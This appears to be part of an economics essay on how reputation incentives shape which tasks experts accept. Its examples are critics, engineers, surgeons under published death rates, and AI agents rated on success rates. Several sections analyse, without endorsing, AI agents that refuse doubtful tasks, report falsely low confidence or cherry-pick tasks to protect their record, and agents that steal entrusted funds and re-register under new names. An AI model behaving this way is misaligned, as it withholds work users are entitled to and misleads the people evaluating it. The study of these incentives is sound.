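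Ely and Välimäki showed that the losses can be avoided when customers also have long-run interests. A customer who will need a mechanic for years might accept some risk now to learn whether this one is honest. Hiding old repairs from customers is less promising. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation under Bounded and Fading Memory*, found that the market still collapses if customers see a long stretch of recent history. If they see only a short stretch, the market survives, but customers learn too little to change their decisions.

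Some experimental evidence supports the mechanic's motive. *Doing Bad to Look Good*, by Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues, found that people behaved badly to build a good image when this raised their later earnings, but not when only their image was at stake.

### Advice that nobody can check

The mechanic's customers can see what he did, but an adviser who recommends doing nothing may leave no outcome to judge. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) gives the example of an analyst who advises against investing in a start-up. If nobody funds it, nobody finds out whether it would have been profitable. Similarly, a referee who persuades a journal to reject a paper makes other researchers less likely to read it and disagree.

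In another of their examples, a critic reviews a film by a little-known director. Suppose good critics judge films correctly 90% of the time and bad critics 60%, and this critic has a reputation of 0.5. Before any review, everyone thinks the film has a 40% chance of being good. The critic likes it, which raises her own estimate to 67%.

If she recommends it, people will go and find out. Her reputation will rise to 0.6 if they like it and fall to 0.2 if they don't, which gives an expected reputation of

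0.667 × 0.6 + 0.333 × 0.2 = 0.467.

If she pans it, people will stay away. They will have to judge her by how plausible her review sounds, and a bad review of an unpromising film sounds plausible. If they take it as honest, they will think there is an 82% chance that she was right, and her reputation will be

0.818 × 0.6 + 0.182 × 0.2 = 0.527.

So she gives a bad review to a film she thinks is probably good. If people were going to see it anyway, a bad review would give her an expected reputation of only 0.333, and she would tell the truth.

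If audiences always learned how good a film was, this critic could review honestly whenever its initial chance of being good was between 25% and 75%. When a bad review keeps people away, the range shrinks to between 50% and 75%. Camara and Dupuis call the result a barrier to entry, because critics can no longer credibly recommend unknown products, the ones that most need a recommendation.

A better reputation can make the problem worse. Only a respected critic can prevent a bad review from being tested, because it may keep audiences away from the film, whereas a lesser critic's would not. Camara and Dupuis call this the "guru effect". Adding a second critic helps if one critic alone could have kept audiences away, because the second may recommend the film and send people to see it. If one critic alone could not have done so, adding a second can make both less truthful, because two bad reviews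 together might keep audiences away.

Experts can also avoid a test without refusing work. *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* mentions attorneys who choose between a settlement with known terms and a trial that will test their skill, and doctors who choose between a drug with known effects and surgery. An AI agent might do the same by reporting low confidence so that the user does the task herself. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) includes this possibility in its model.

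*Risky Advice and Reputational Bias* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) identifies another way a good reputation can make an expert more cautious. In its model, an expert has private evidence about a risky option and recommends it only if the evidence is strong enough. If failures reveal more than successes about an expert of high standing, she demands stronger evidence as her reputation grows, so her risky recommendations become rarer and more accurate. Someone who followed only her success rate might conclude that her judgement had improved, when she had only become more selective. In the model, a bonus paid only for successes makes her less cautious.

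Outside evidence can help evaluators learn about an expert without changing what she withholds. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, the expert also does routine work, and occasional public reports on it eventually reveal her ability. If the reports are rare enough, they do not change her initial choices about which certificates to release, so clients still lose the projects she blocks.

### Hard tasks as an excuse

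*The Hidden Perils of Career Concerns in R&D Organizations* (Siemsen, 2008) presents a model in which engineers who care about their reputations choose solutions that are too difficult. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that managers are timid.

In this model, the manager sees how hard the engineer's chosen solution was and whether it worked, but not which other solutions were available. The engineer knows his ability, but the manager doesn't. The table uses invented chances of success for an engineer whose reputation is 0.5.

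| Solution | Able engineer's chance | Weak engineer's chance | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure | Able engineer's expected reputation | Weak engineer's expected reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 75% | 0.559 | 0.167 | 0.539 | 0.461 |
| Moderately hard | 70% | 30% | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.580 | 0.420 |
| Very hard | 5% | 1% | 0.833 | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.493 |

The able engineer prefers the moderately hard solution because it gives him the best chance to show his ability. The weak engineer prefers the very hard one. He will almost certainly fail at it, but so would almost everyone else, so the failure barely counts against him. Both pass up the easy solution, which has a good chance of success. In every row their expected reputations average 0.5, as in Holmström's model, but each engineer knows which column applies to him.

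The engineer's choice changes if the manager can see the options he turned down. A weak engineer who chose the very hard solution would then reveal his weakness, because an able one would have chosen differently. He therefore has to copy the able engineer, and both choose the task that best distinguishes able engineers from weak ones.

*Why Genius Leads to Adversity* (Katok and Siemsen, 2011) tested these predictions with 192 people who played managers and employees over a computer network. Employees chose between an easier and a harder option with stated chances of success, without doing any real work, and managers decided on promotions. Employees tended to choose harder tasks to improve their reputations. A direct reward for success made weak employees less likely to choose them but had no effect on able ones. Weak employees also lost less productivity when managers could see both options.

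A hard task excuses failure only if the evaluator knows it was hard. An agent judged on a plain success rate would still choose easy tasks, but a weak agent might choose very hard ones if every result were reported with a difficulty grade.

### When silence counts as bad news

If a seller publishes a success rate but not its coverage, customers might reasonably suspect that the coverage is poor. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that such suspicion leads sellers who can prove their quality to reveal it, even if no law requires them to.

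Suppose that sellers of AI agents know what share of all offered tasks their agents complete, and that these shares are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A seller can prove its figure or keep quiet, but cannot lie. If every seller kept quiet, customers would assume the average, 50%. Sellers with figures above 50% would then publish them. The silent sellers would now average 25%, so those above 25% would publish too. This would continue until every seller with a figure above 0% had published.

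The argument depends on customers knowing that the seller has a figure. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some sellers can hide bad news if others have nothing to disclose. Suppose half the sellers never counted the tasks their agents declined, and cannot prove that they didn't. Customers can't tell these sellers from those who are hiding a figure. Sellers who have a figure will publish it if it is above about 41% and otherwise stay silent. Among the silent sellers, those with no figure average 50% and those hiding one average about 21%. Together they average 41%, so customers who assume that average for every silent seller overrate the ones hiding a figure. If only 10% of sellers had no figure, the cutoff would fall to 24%.

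A blank week in the earlier example works the same way, since a refusal can pass for a week without an offer. If sellers had to log every offered task, they would lose that excuse, and Grossman and Milgrom's result would hold again as long as customers drew the right conclusion from a seller's silence. Naive customers would not, so a seller who dealt only with them could hide any figure.

People may also withhold provable facts because those facts would make them look bad in some other way. In Orzach (2025), *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, an adviser wants to seem unbiased and may keep quiet about evidence that would help the person he advises. If he cares enough about his reputation and can commit to a disclosure policy in advance, the person he advises gets the best possible outcome.

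### Predicted choices and biases

The table below sorts the predictions by what the evaluator knows. It assumes the agent chooses tasks mainly for its reputation. A private signal means the agent knows something about its chance of success that the evaluator does not. The last column describes the error in taking the success rate at face value. The table omits the mechanic and the film critic because the mechanic's customers never learn whether a repair was right, and the critic's audience never learns whether a negative review was right.

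| Refusals visible? | Difficulty known? | Private signal? | Predicted choice | Bias in the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Yes | No | A risk-averse agent avoids informative tasks | None after adjusting for difficulty, but the evaluator learns slowly |
| Either | No | No | The agent cannot select tasks by their expected result | None from the agent's choices, though customers may have offered an unusual mix |
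| Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak agents copy able ones and take moderately hard tasks | Downward compared with easier work, but the gap between able and weak agents is clear |
| No | Yes | Yes | Able agents take moderately hard tasks and weak agents very hard ones | Downward, and weak agents' failures reveal little |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent declines too much if refusals do not suggest weakness, and may accept too much if they do | Upward if it declines doubtful tasks, though low coverage gives a warning |
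| No | No | Yes | With a naive evaluator, the agent takes only tasks with a better than average chance of success | Upward, by an amount that the published results do not show |

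## Who has a reputation to protect when the worker is an AI agent

The manager in Holmström's model owns her record, earns the pay, knows the odds of each project and decides whether to go ahead. With an AI agent, several parties usually divide these roles. With Fin, for example, a model reads the customer's question, Intercom collects the fee, and the business that uses Fin decides which topics go straight to a human.

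The table applies four of Holmström's assumptions to each party. The product is the agent as customers know it, such as Fin. The vendor is the company that sells the product, such as Intercom, whether or not that company trained the model.

| Assumption | Model | Product | Operator | Developer or vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Until the next version | The name lasts, but the model behind it may change | Usually a known business, sometimes an anonymous account | Yes |
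| Uncertain ability | Yes, though heavy use soon reveals it | Yes, and it varies with the configuration | Yes | Yes, especially for new releases |
| Pay that depends on reputation | None | Its earnings go to its owner | Yes, if customers can go elsewhere | Yes |
| A say over tasks | Can decline tasks that reach it | Follows its routing rules | Decides which tasks reach the model | Sets the defaults and trains the model when to refuse |

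The developer or vendor is most like Holmström's manager, because its sales depend on what buyers believe about its agents. But it rarely sees a task before the agent accepts it. The model receives the task and may be able to roughly predict whether it will fail, but it earns nothing. Career concerns can therefore affect which tasks an agent accepts only if the model or the rules around it reflect the company's incentive.

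### Copies and new versions

Zhang and colleagues build on Holmström's idea of reputation in a formal model of AI labour markets. An agent has an ability θ that clients can't observe. It accepts or rejects each job and then chooses how much effort to make, which for an AI agent largely means computing power. The job produces a value Z that depends on ability, effort and luck. The client sees only Z, so the payment p can depend only on Z. Because an agent can run as many copies, it can do many jobs k in the same period t. It maximizes

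Σₜ δᵗ [ Σₖ p(Zₖₜ) − cₜ ],

where c is its costs and δ is the weight it gives to the next period's income compared with this period's. Its reputation is the market's probability distribution for θ. The agent can test itself in private, so it generally knows its ability better than the market does.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that taking more tasks can help an agent's reputation, because each one adds evidence to its history. Holmström's result limits this claim, because if evaluators update correctly, their opinion of an agent doesn't rise on average, however many tasks it takes. More evidence helps only an agent that the market undervalues. Suppose able agents succeed on 90% of tasks and weak ones on 50%, and an agent starts with a reputation of 0.5. After ten tasks, an able agent can expect a reputation of 0.90 and a weak one 0.10. An agent that knew it was able would want all ten tasks,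 while one that didn't know would expect its reputation to stay at 0.5 and, if risk-averse, would rather avoid them.

Copying also shortens the period in which a reputation is uncertain. Ten projects might take a human manager years, but ten copies of an agent could finish ten tasks in an hour. A project poses the most risk to Holmström's manager while her employer is unsure of her, so that risk should fall quickly for a heavily used model.

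A new version of an agent makes its ability uncertain again. Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure that the old version was able, but sees a 30% chance that an update has made its old results irrelevant, in which case its reputation would be 0.5. The agent's reputation then falls to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. If it now takes the informative project from the earlier table, the standard deviation of its reputation afterwards is 0.159, compared with 0.058 before the update. Developers who release new versions often could therefore sustain career concerns, consistent with Holmström's finding that these concerns last only if ability keeps changing.

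A single copy of an agent has little effect on the record that all the copies share. If the copies have together completed 9,500 of 10,000 tasks, and one copy accepts another task with a 70% chance of success, the expected success rate falls by only 0.0025 percentage points. A rule that made the copies accept 2,000 such tasks would lower it from 95% to 90.8%. Whoever trains or configures the agent therefore has much more influence over the record than any one copy.

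### Names that an owner can abandon

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) ask when reputation alone can keep an agent honest if its owner can abandon its name and register another. They distinguish an agent's protocol identity, the account that carries its ratings, from its economic identity, the person or company that would bear the consequences of misconduct. An agent on an open registry has a protocol identity but may not have an economic one.

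In their model, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money customers have entrusted to it and starts again with a damaged or new reputation. A better reputation and a longer record bring in more business, which raises both the future fees the agent would lose by stealing and the amount it could steal.

Suppose customers entrust an agent with $100 each period. It earns a 10% fee, could steal 60%, and values next period's income at 90% of this period's. Honest work is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = $100 to it, ignoring its costs. Stealing brings $60 now, plus 90% of whatever a new identity would be worth next period. The agent does better by stealing if a new identity is worth more than about $44. A $20 deposit that it would lose by stealing would raise the threshold to about $67.

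A good reputation can make misconduct more tempting. If the agent valued next period's income at only 80% of this period's, honest work would be worth half of whatever customers entrusted to it each period. Suppose it could still steal 60%, but stealing carried a fixed cost of $20 and a new identity was worth nothing. If customers entrusted it with $100, stealing would be worth $40 and honest work $50, but if they entrusted it with $1,000, stealing would be worth $580 and honest work $500. The agent would stay honest until its reputation attracted more than $200 a period. Gatta and colleagues prove that temptation grows with reputation if the amount the agent could steal rises fast enough compared with the future value of staying honest.

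Their agent doesn't choose among tasks, but easily obtained new identities would affect that choice too. Suppose an agent with a reputation of 0.5 takes the informative project. If the project fails, the owner can register the agent under a new name and return to 0.5, which raises the expected reputation to 0.60. The owner therefore wants the project, as the insured managers do in Holmström and Ricart i Costa's model. Evaluators who understood this would trust new names less, because some would belong to agents that had already failed.

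*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's registrations on different blockchains to a single account. A penalty would stay on that account even if the owner removed the penalized registration. This would make it harder to escape a bad record by moving to another blockchain, though an owner might still open a new account.

### How an incentive could reach the model

A model that earns nothing can still act as if it had a reputation to protect, even without any concept of reputation, if its training rewarded that behaviour. Zhang and colleagues propose training agents in simulated markets through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. The effect on refusals would depend on the scoring. If a success scored 1 and a failure or refusal scored 0, refusing would never increase the model's reward. If a refusal scored 0.4, the model would do best to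 refuse any task with less than a 40% chance of success. If the reward was the success rate on accepted tasks, the model would do best to cherry-pick, refusing any task likely to lower its average.

A vendor could produce the same result by accident. If it tried several configurations of an agent and kept the one with the highest resolution rate, it would tend to pick one that passed more of the hard questions to humans.

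Once a model is trained, a bad rating changes it only if the developer uses the rating in further training. The rating can still affect the agent's behaviour through the prompt. For example, the operator could write that the agent's rating decides how much work it gets, or the software could show the agent its past scores. Only experiments can show whether models then choose tasks differently.

Product rules, such as those that send certain topics straight to a human, apply regardless of what the model has learned. Since mid-2026, businesses using Fin have been able to see how many conversations such rules kept from the agent. An outsider who sees only the resolution rate can't tell how much of it is due to the model and how much to the rules.

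### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. In the first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task would authorize the client to rate it, so a declined task would have left no rating. Under the rules in use since January 2026, anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the accounts that manage it. A client whose task the agent declined can now give it a bad rating, but so can someone who never offered it a task.

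A later draft on Ethereum's website lets an owner transfer an agent's identity to someone else. The agent's registration file has fields for its name, description and web addresses, but no field for the language model it runs on. An owner could therefore replace the model and keep the ratings.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Owners had left many of the others as placeholders. Among agents registered on more than one blockchain, scores on one did not correlate significantly with scores on another.

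The registry held about 155,000 ratings. Between 98.7% and 100% of them, depending on the blockchain, included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have hired the agents without providing evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also checked payment histories on Base, where 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the type of payment that clients normally use for these agents.

The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its standard summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Submitting a rating typically cost $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

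Many of the reviewers appear to be fake. Xiong and colleagues traced the account that first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged groups that shared a source. These groups included 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Unrelated people can receive their first funds from the same source, so some of those reviewers may be genuine. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels. Without the flagged ratings, 86.8% of rated agents on Base would have no ratings, compared with 15.8% on Ethereum.

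Few of these agents have much income that a reputation could protect. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median amount received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. Posting fake ratings would also be a far cheaper way for an owner to raise an agent's score than turning down difficult work.

Ratings would be more informative if they came from real, paid tasks. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, under which a client deposits payment for a job and an evaluator decides whether the agent receives it. This would tie each result to a funded task, but readers could calculate coverage only if the record also included declined offers.

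### What vendors earn from a resolution

Customer-service agents are a clearer case of pay that depends on results. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if Fin gives an answer and the customer leaves without asking for more help, even if the customer never confirms that the answer helped. In the version of Fin that works with other companies' helpdesk software, 24 hours of silence from the customer is enough. Intercom therefore charges even when a frustrated customer gives up, though it removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

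Intercom charges nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply, but it charges $0.99 if Fin gives an answer and the customer doesn't reply. Intercom therefore has some financial reason to prefer an agent that answers over one that asks for clarification.

The price also gives Intercom a reason to have Fin attempt too much, which is the opposite of cherry-picking. Intercom earns nothing from a failed attempt or from an ordinary transfer to a human. If an attempt costs Intercom 10 cents in computing, Intercom profits on average whenever Fin has more than about a 10% chance of a resolution. A customer who is harmed as much by a wrong answer as helped by a right one would want Fin to try only if its chance was above 50%. Between 10% and 50%, the fee encourages attempts that the customer would be better off without.

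A vendor that also advertises its resolution rate has a reason to limit those attempts. In Intercom's example of 1,000 conversations, Fin had the chance to answer 500 and resolved 250. If it took on another 100 and resolved 20, Intercom would earn $19.80 more and the automation rate would rise from 25% to 27%, but the resolution rate would fall from 50% to 45%. The business using Fin can also limit unwanted attempts by adding rules that send customers to a human, or by cancelling its subscription.

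Intercom charges for some transfers to a human. If a business sets up a procedure that ends with one, Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin completes the procedure. For sales enquiries, Sher lists a charge of $9.99 when Fin classifies a potential buyer as meeting the business's criteria and $0.99 when it classifies the buyer as not meeting them. The business sets the criteria, but Intercom earns about ten times as much when Fin classifies a buyer as meeting them.

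Zendesk, another customer-service vendor, counts more resolutions in its headline rate than it charges for. If a customer doesn't follow up within 72 hours, a language model evaluates whether the agent resolved the request. Zendesk calls the resolution "verified" if the model finds that the agent did and "contained" if not. It charges only for verified resolutions, but in May 2026 it began to include contained resolutions in its automated resolution rate too (Zendesk, 2026).

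Suppose 35 out of 100 conversations end in verified resolutions, 15 in contained resolutions and 40 with a human, while 10 contain only small talk. The old formula gives a rate of 35% and the new one gives 50%, although the bill is the same. Zendesk keeps the 10 small-talk conversations in the denominator. If it left them out, as Intercom does when a user only says hello, the new rate would be 56%. A buyer can't safely compare the two vendors' headline percentages without adjusting for these differences.

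Pricing can also change which tasks customers offer. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* explains that the company charges only for completed tasks and that this encourages clients to send it as many interactions as possible. Decagon lets customers pay either for every conversation or, at a higher price per conversation, only for those its agent resolves.

Suppose a human answer costs a business $5, and an agent costs either 50 cents per conversation or $1 per resolution. If the business pays per conversation, trying the agent first saves money on average only when the agent has more than a 10% chance of resolving the conversation. If it pays per resolution, trying the agent first saves money on average however small the chance, as long as failed attempts do no harm. A business paying per resolution would therefore send the agent more of its hardest conversations, and the agent's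 success rate would fall even though its ability had not changed.

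## Evidence from surgeons, contractors and other rated professionals

New York has published death rates after heart bypass surgery for each hospital since December 1990 and for each surgeon since 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These "report cards" resemble an AI agent's track record in two ways. Surgeons can examine a patient and decline to operate, because most bypass operations are planned in advance, and the published rates count only patients who had the operation.

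Both states adjust the death rates for how ill the patients were. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) give three reasons why surgeons might still avoid very sick patients. First, the state's data may show only that a patient has diabetes when the surgeon knows it is unusually severe. Second, weak surgeons may avoid the sickest patients because those patients' results reveal more about a surgeon's skill, much like the results of the informative project in Holmström's model. Third, a risk-averse surgeon may worry about a run of bad luck, which is more likely with patients whose results are hard to predict.

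### Fewer sick patients in New York and Pennsylvania

Earlier studies had followed only patients who had surgery, so their data left out anyone a surgeon turned away. Dranove and colleagues also followed 1.77 million elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they later had a bypass. Because a heart attack is an emergency, surgeons have little influence over who is in this group. If bypass patients became healthier on average while heart-attack patients did not, someone was probably selecting healthier patients for surgery.

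The study measured how ill patients were by how much hospitals had spent on them in the year before admission. The table shows how that spending changed between 1990 and 1994, adjusted for inflation.

| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| Bypass surgery | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

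After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that report cards had reduced the average severity of illness among bypass patients by 4–5%. They found no such reduction among heart-attack patients.

After the report cards began, a heart-attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients were about as likely as before to have a bypass, but less likely to have an angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a small balloon. Their angioplasty rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, from 8.8%, although the report cards covered only bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals had become more cautious about all invasive treatment of very sick patients.

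The sicker patients did worse. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by 2.3 percentage points more than healthier patients' did, on a base of 9.4%, and their rate of further heart attacks rose by 0.5 points more, on a base of 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was weaker. In one version of the analysis, the sicker patients' death rate rose by 0.8 points, but in another the change was not statistically significant.

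Yet among patients who had a bypass, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to the healthier mix of patients. Looking only at those patients, as earlier researchers had, would have suggested that surgery had improved.

In an invented example, a surgeon's published death rate can fall while more patients die. Of 100 patients, 80 are moderately ill and have a 2% chance of dying with surgery and 4% without it. The other 20 are severely ill and have a 10% chance of dying with surgery and 20% without it. A surgeon who operates on everyone can expect 3.6 deaths, a rate of 3.6%. A surgeon who declines the severely ill can publish a rate of 2%, but 5.6 of the 100 patients can be expected to die.

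The estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else changed in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time. When the researchers used only the three nearby states for comparison, the shift from sick to healthy patients remained and the harm to sicker patients was still large, but the rise in hospital spending was no longer significant. They could observe at most the first four years of the report cards, which was too short a time for weak surgeons to leave or for good ones to invest much in their skills.

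In the two report-card states, severely ill heart-attack patients also became more concentrated in teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. Sending difficult cases to the best hospitals is a benefit of publishing results, though it also changes the mix of patients behind each hospital's rate.

### Studies that found less avoidance

Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, found little sign that sick patients in New York were losing access to surgery. The share of elderly New Yorkers who went to other states for a bypass fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. Elderly heart-attack patients in New York also became more likely to have the operation, and deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33%, compared with 19% nationwide.

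These results conflict less with those of Dranove and colleagues than they seem to. Both studies found that bypass surgery after heart attacks became more common, but the average rate for all elderly patients can rise even if the sickest get no more operations. Peterson and colleagues' data also end in 1992, the year New York began publishing results for individual surgeons. But they did report that the patients having surgery were becoming riskier, which is hard to reconcile with surgeons widely avoiding high-risk patients.

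*The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first identified a hospital as having unusually high mortality, the hospital performed about five fewer bypasses a month, a fall of roughly 10%. Nearly all the patients it lost were low-risk, and the number of high-risk patients did not change significantly.

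If these hospitals had been cherry-picking patients to protect their records, we would expect them to have lost high-risk patients instead. Cutler and colleagues think it more likely that healthier patients, or the doctors who referred them, had time to choose another hospital. Losing these patients left the poorly rated hospitals with a larger share of difficult cases. But comparing hospitals within one state can't show whether all of them became more cautious, because the analysis removes any change common to the whole state.

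The hospitals' risk-adjusted death rate also fell by 1.2 percentage points in the year after the warning, from an average of 3.8% before it. Some of that improvement may have been due to chance, since a hospital is more likely to receive a warning after an unlucky period.

Evidence from outside heart surgery comes from England, which in June 2013 began publishing individual surgeons' death rates after planned operations for bowel cancer. In *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection*, Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018) used a national register of 111,431 people diagnosed with the disease between 2011 and 2015, including those who never had surgery. The equivalent for AI agents would be a list of the tasks they were offered.

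Surgeons performed major operations to remove the cancer in 63.3% of patients before publication and 63.2% afterwards. The predicted death rate of patients who had planned surgery, based on their age, health and tumour, stayed at 2.7%. Surgeons also did not appear to manipulate the data. They could have kept planned operations out of the published figures by reclassifying them as urgent, but the share classified as urgent was 15.5% before publication and 15.6% afterwards.

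The death rate within 90 days of planned surgery fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, faster than the existing trend. The death rate after emergency surgery, which the published figures excluded, did not fall. Vallance and colleagues had no comparison region where results went unpublished, so something else may have improved planned surgery. The study rules out a large shift towards healthier patients, but average figures could hide a few refusals. If surgeons had turned away one patient in 200, each with a 15% predicted risk of death, the average predicted risk would have fallen only from 2.70% to 2.64%.

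### Was reputation the reason?

A change in the mix of patients doesn't show who caused it. Healthier patients may have sought out the surgeon, a cardiologist may have sent sicker ones elsewhere, or the surgeon may have turned sicker ones away. Even if she turned them away, she may have done so because she thought the operation was too dangerous for them.

Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do healthcare report cards cause providers to select patients*, separated surgeons' choices from patients' choices by studying Pennsylvania in the early 1990s, when surgeons already had a reason to improve the results that the state would publish but patients could not yet see any report cards. Any response in that period must have come from surgeons and hospitals. The scheme lowered the death rate of bypass patients by only 0.05 percentage points. Choosing healthier patients and operating better would both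 have lowered it, so they conclude that neither happened.

Their result weakens the case that surgeons caused the whole shift in Pennsylvania, but it covers a period before anyone outside the scheme had seen a score. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) objects that surgeons have less reason to select patients before their results are public. The test would miss surgeons who start selecting patients only once colleagues and newspapers can see their death rates.

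Doctors have often said that report cards affect whom they treat. In Schneider and Epstein's (1996) survey of heart specialists in Pennsylvania, 63% of surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. In a later survey reported in HealthDay's *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients*, 79% of doctors agreed that publishing death rates had influenced whether they performed angioplasty on certain patients.

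*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that asked New York surgeons to compare two patients with the same risk of dying. One needed a bypass, which would count in the surgeon's published results, and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, which would not. Two-thirds said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. Because the risk was the same, general caution about risky surgery can't explain the answer. Concern about published results may explain it, but the operations also differ in other ways, and a torn aorta is usually a more urgent emergency. Surgeons may also act differently with real patients than they say they would in a survey.

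Some states stopped counting heart-attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood, in their published death rates. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors became less reluctant to treat such patients afterwards. If doctors had avoided these patients only because they thought treatment would not help, removing them from the statistics should have made no difference. The change is what we would expect if doctors had been protecting their records, but it is not proof, because they may have changed their minds about the treatment at the same time.

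*The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* found that surgeons with the highest patient death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report card, but it found no link between performance and later market share. Ashish Jha, one of its authors, told the Commonwealth Fund in *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings* that there was no real evidence that patients used the ratings. Surgeons may therefore worry more about the opinion of colleagues and employers than about losing patients. That is still a career concern in Holmström's sense if those opinions affect their future work, but shame or fear of a lawsuit could also explain the departures.

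Together, the studies make a good case that some surgeons turned away patients to protect their records. They don't show how many surgeons did this, and the evidence from England suggests that publishing results doesn't have to cause it on a large scale.

### The dispute over risk adjustment

If risk adjustment were perfect, accepting sicker patients would not, on average, make a surgeon of average skill look worse. A weak surgeon could still have a reason to avoid the sickest patients, since they would expose her lack of skill. The usual method uses each patient's age, illnesses and other recorded details to predict her chance of dying, then adds up these predictions to get the expected number of deaths. New York divides the actual number of deaths by the expected number and multiplies the result by the state's average death rate. Its database covers about 40 medical conditions.

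In the invented example, a correct model would predict 3.6 deaths among all 100 patients and 1.6 among the 80 moderately ill ones. Either surgeon would have as many deaths as predicted, so a surgeon would gain nothing by declining severely ill patients. If the model instead put the risk of severely ill patients at 6% rather than 10%, it would predict only 2.8 deaths among all 100, and the surgeon who operated on everyone would appear 29% worse than predicted. If it put their risk at 14%, she would appear 18% better, and surgeons would gain by seeking out severely ill patients.

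*A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* reports that British heart surgeons found that EuroSCORE II, a widely used model, predicted deaths poorly in emergency surgery. A model can be accurate for the average patient and still be wrong about the few patients a surgeon hesitates to operate on. Leivaditis and colleagues add that patients from poor areas often arrive later and have less support at home, which affects their recovery but is only partly recorded in the data.

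Supporters of report cards can cite New York, where the risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%, at the best hospitals as well as the worst. A healthier mix of patients could not explain this if the risk adjustment fully captured the patients' condition. But the adjusted rate would also fall if surgeons avoided patients who were sicker than their records showed, or recorded more illnesses for the patients they accepted. Cutler and colleagues also note that a study of Massachusetts, which had no report cards at the time, found a decline similar to New York's between 1990 and 1992.

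Even with a correct model, a surgeon's results depend partly on luck. A surgeon who performs 100 operations a year, each with a 2% risk of death, can expect two deaths on average. She has about a one-in-seven chance of four or more, which would be at least double her expected rate. The published figures for England include surgeons with as few as 10 operations in the period, and one death in 10 operations is a rate of 10%. A surgeon near the bottom of a ranking might therefore reasonably refuse a risky patient, even if the model is fair to her on average.

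Dranove and colleagues saw a potential problem in report cards that cover only patients who had a particular operation, and called for research on whether covering everyone with the illness would work better. If a hospital's record covered all its heart-attack patients, a patient refused surgery would still count. Refusing would then help the hospital's record only if the patient was better off without surgery. This approach would address refusals directly, while risk adjustment tries to estimate their effect.

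### Job-training agencies paid by results

The surgeons' rewards for a good record were mostly indirect. The US Job Training Partnership Act, which funded training for poor and unemployed people from the early 1980s until 2000, rewarded good records directly by giving local agencies extra funds if enough of their trainees found work. Only people an agency had enrolled counted toward its record, so critics feared that agencies would pick applicants who would have found jobs anyway.

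Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, studied who was accepted at a training centre in Corpus Christi, Texas. They had data on all applicants, so they could see whom the centre turned away. Its caseworkers tended to favour the applicants with the poorest job prospects, even though this hurt the centre's results. The caseworkers seem to have wanted to help the people who needed it most, and the financial reward for good results did not outweigh that.

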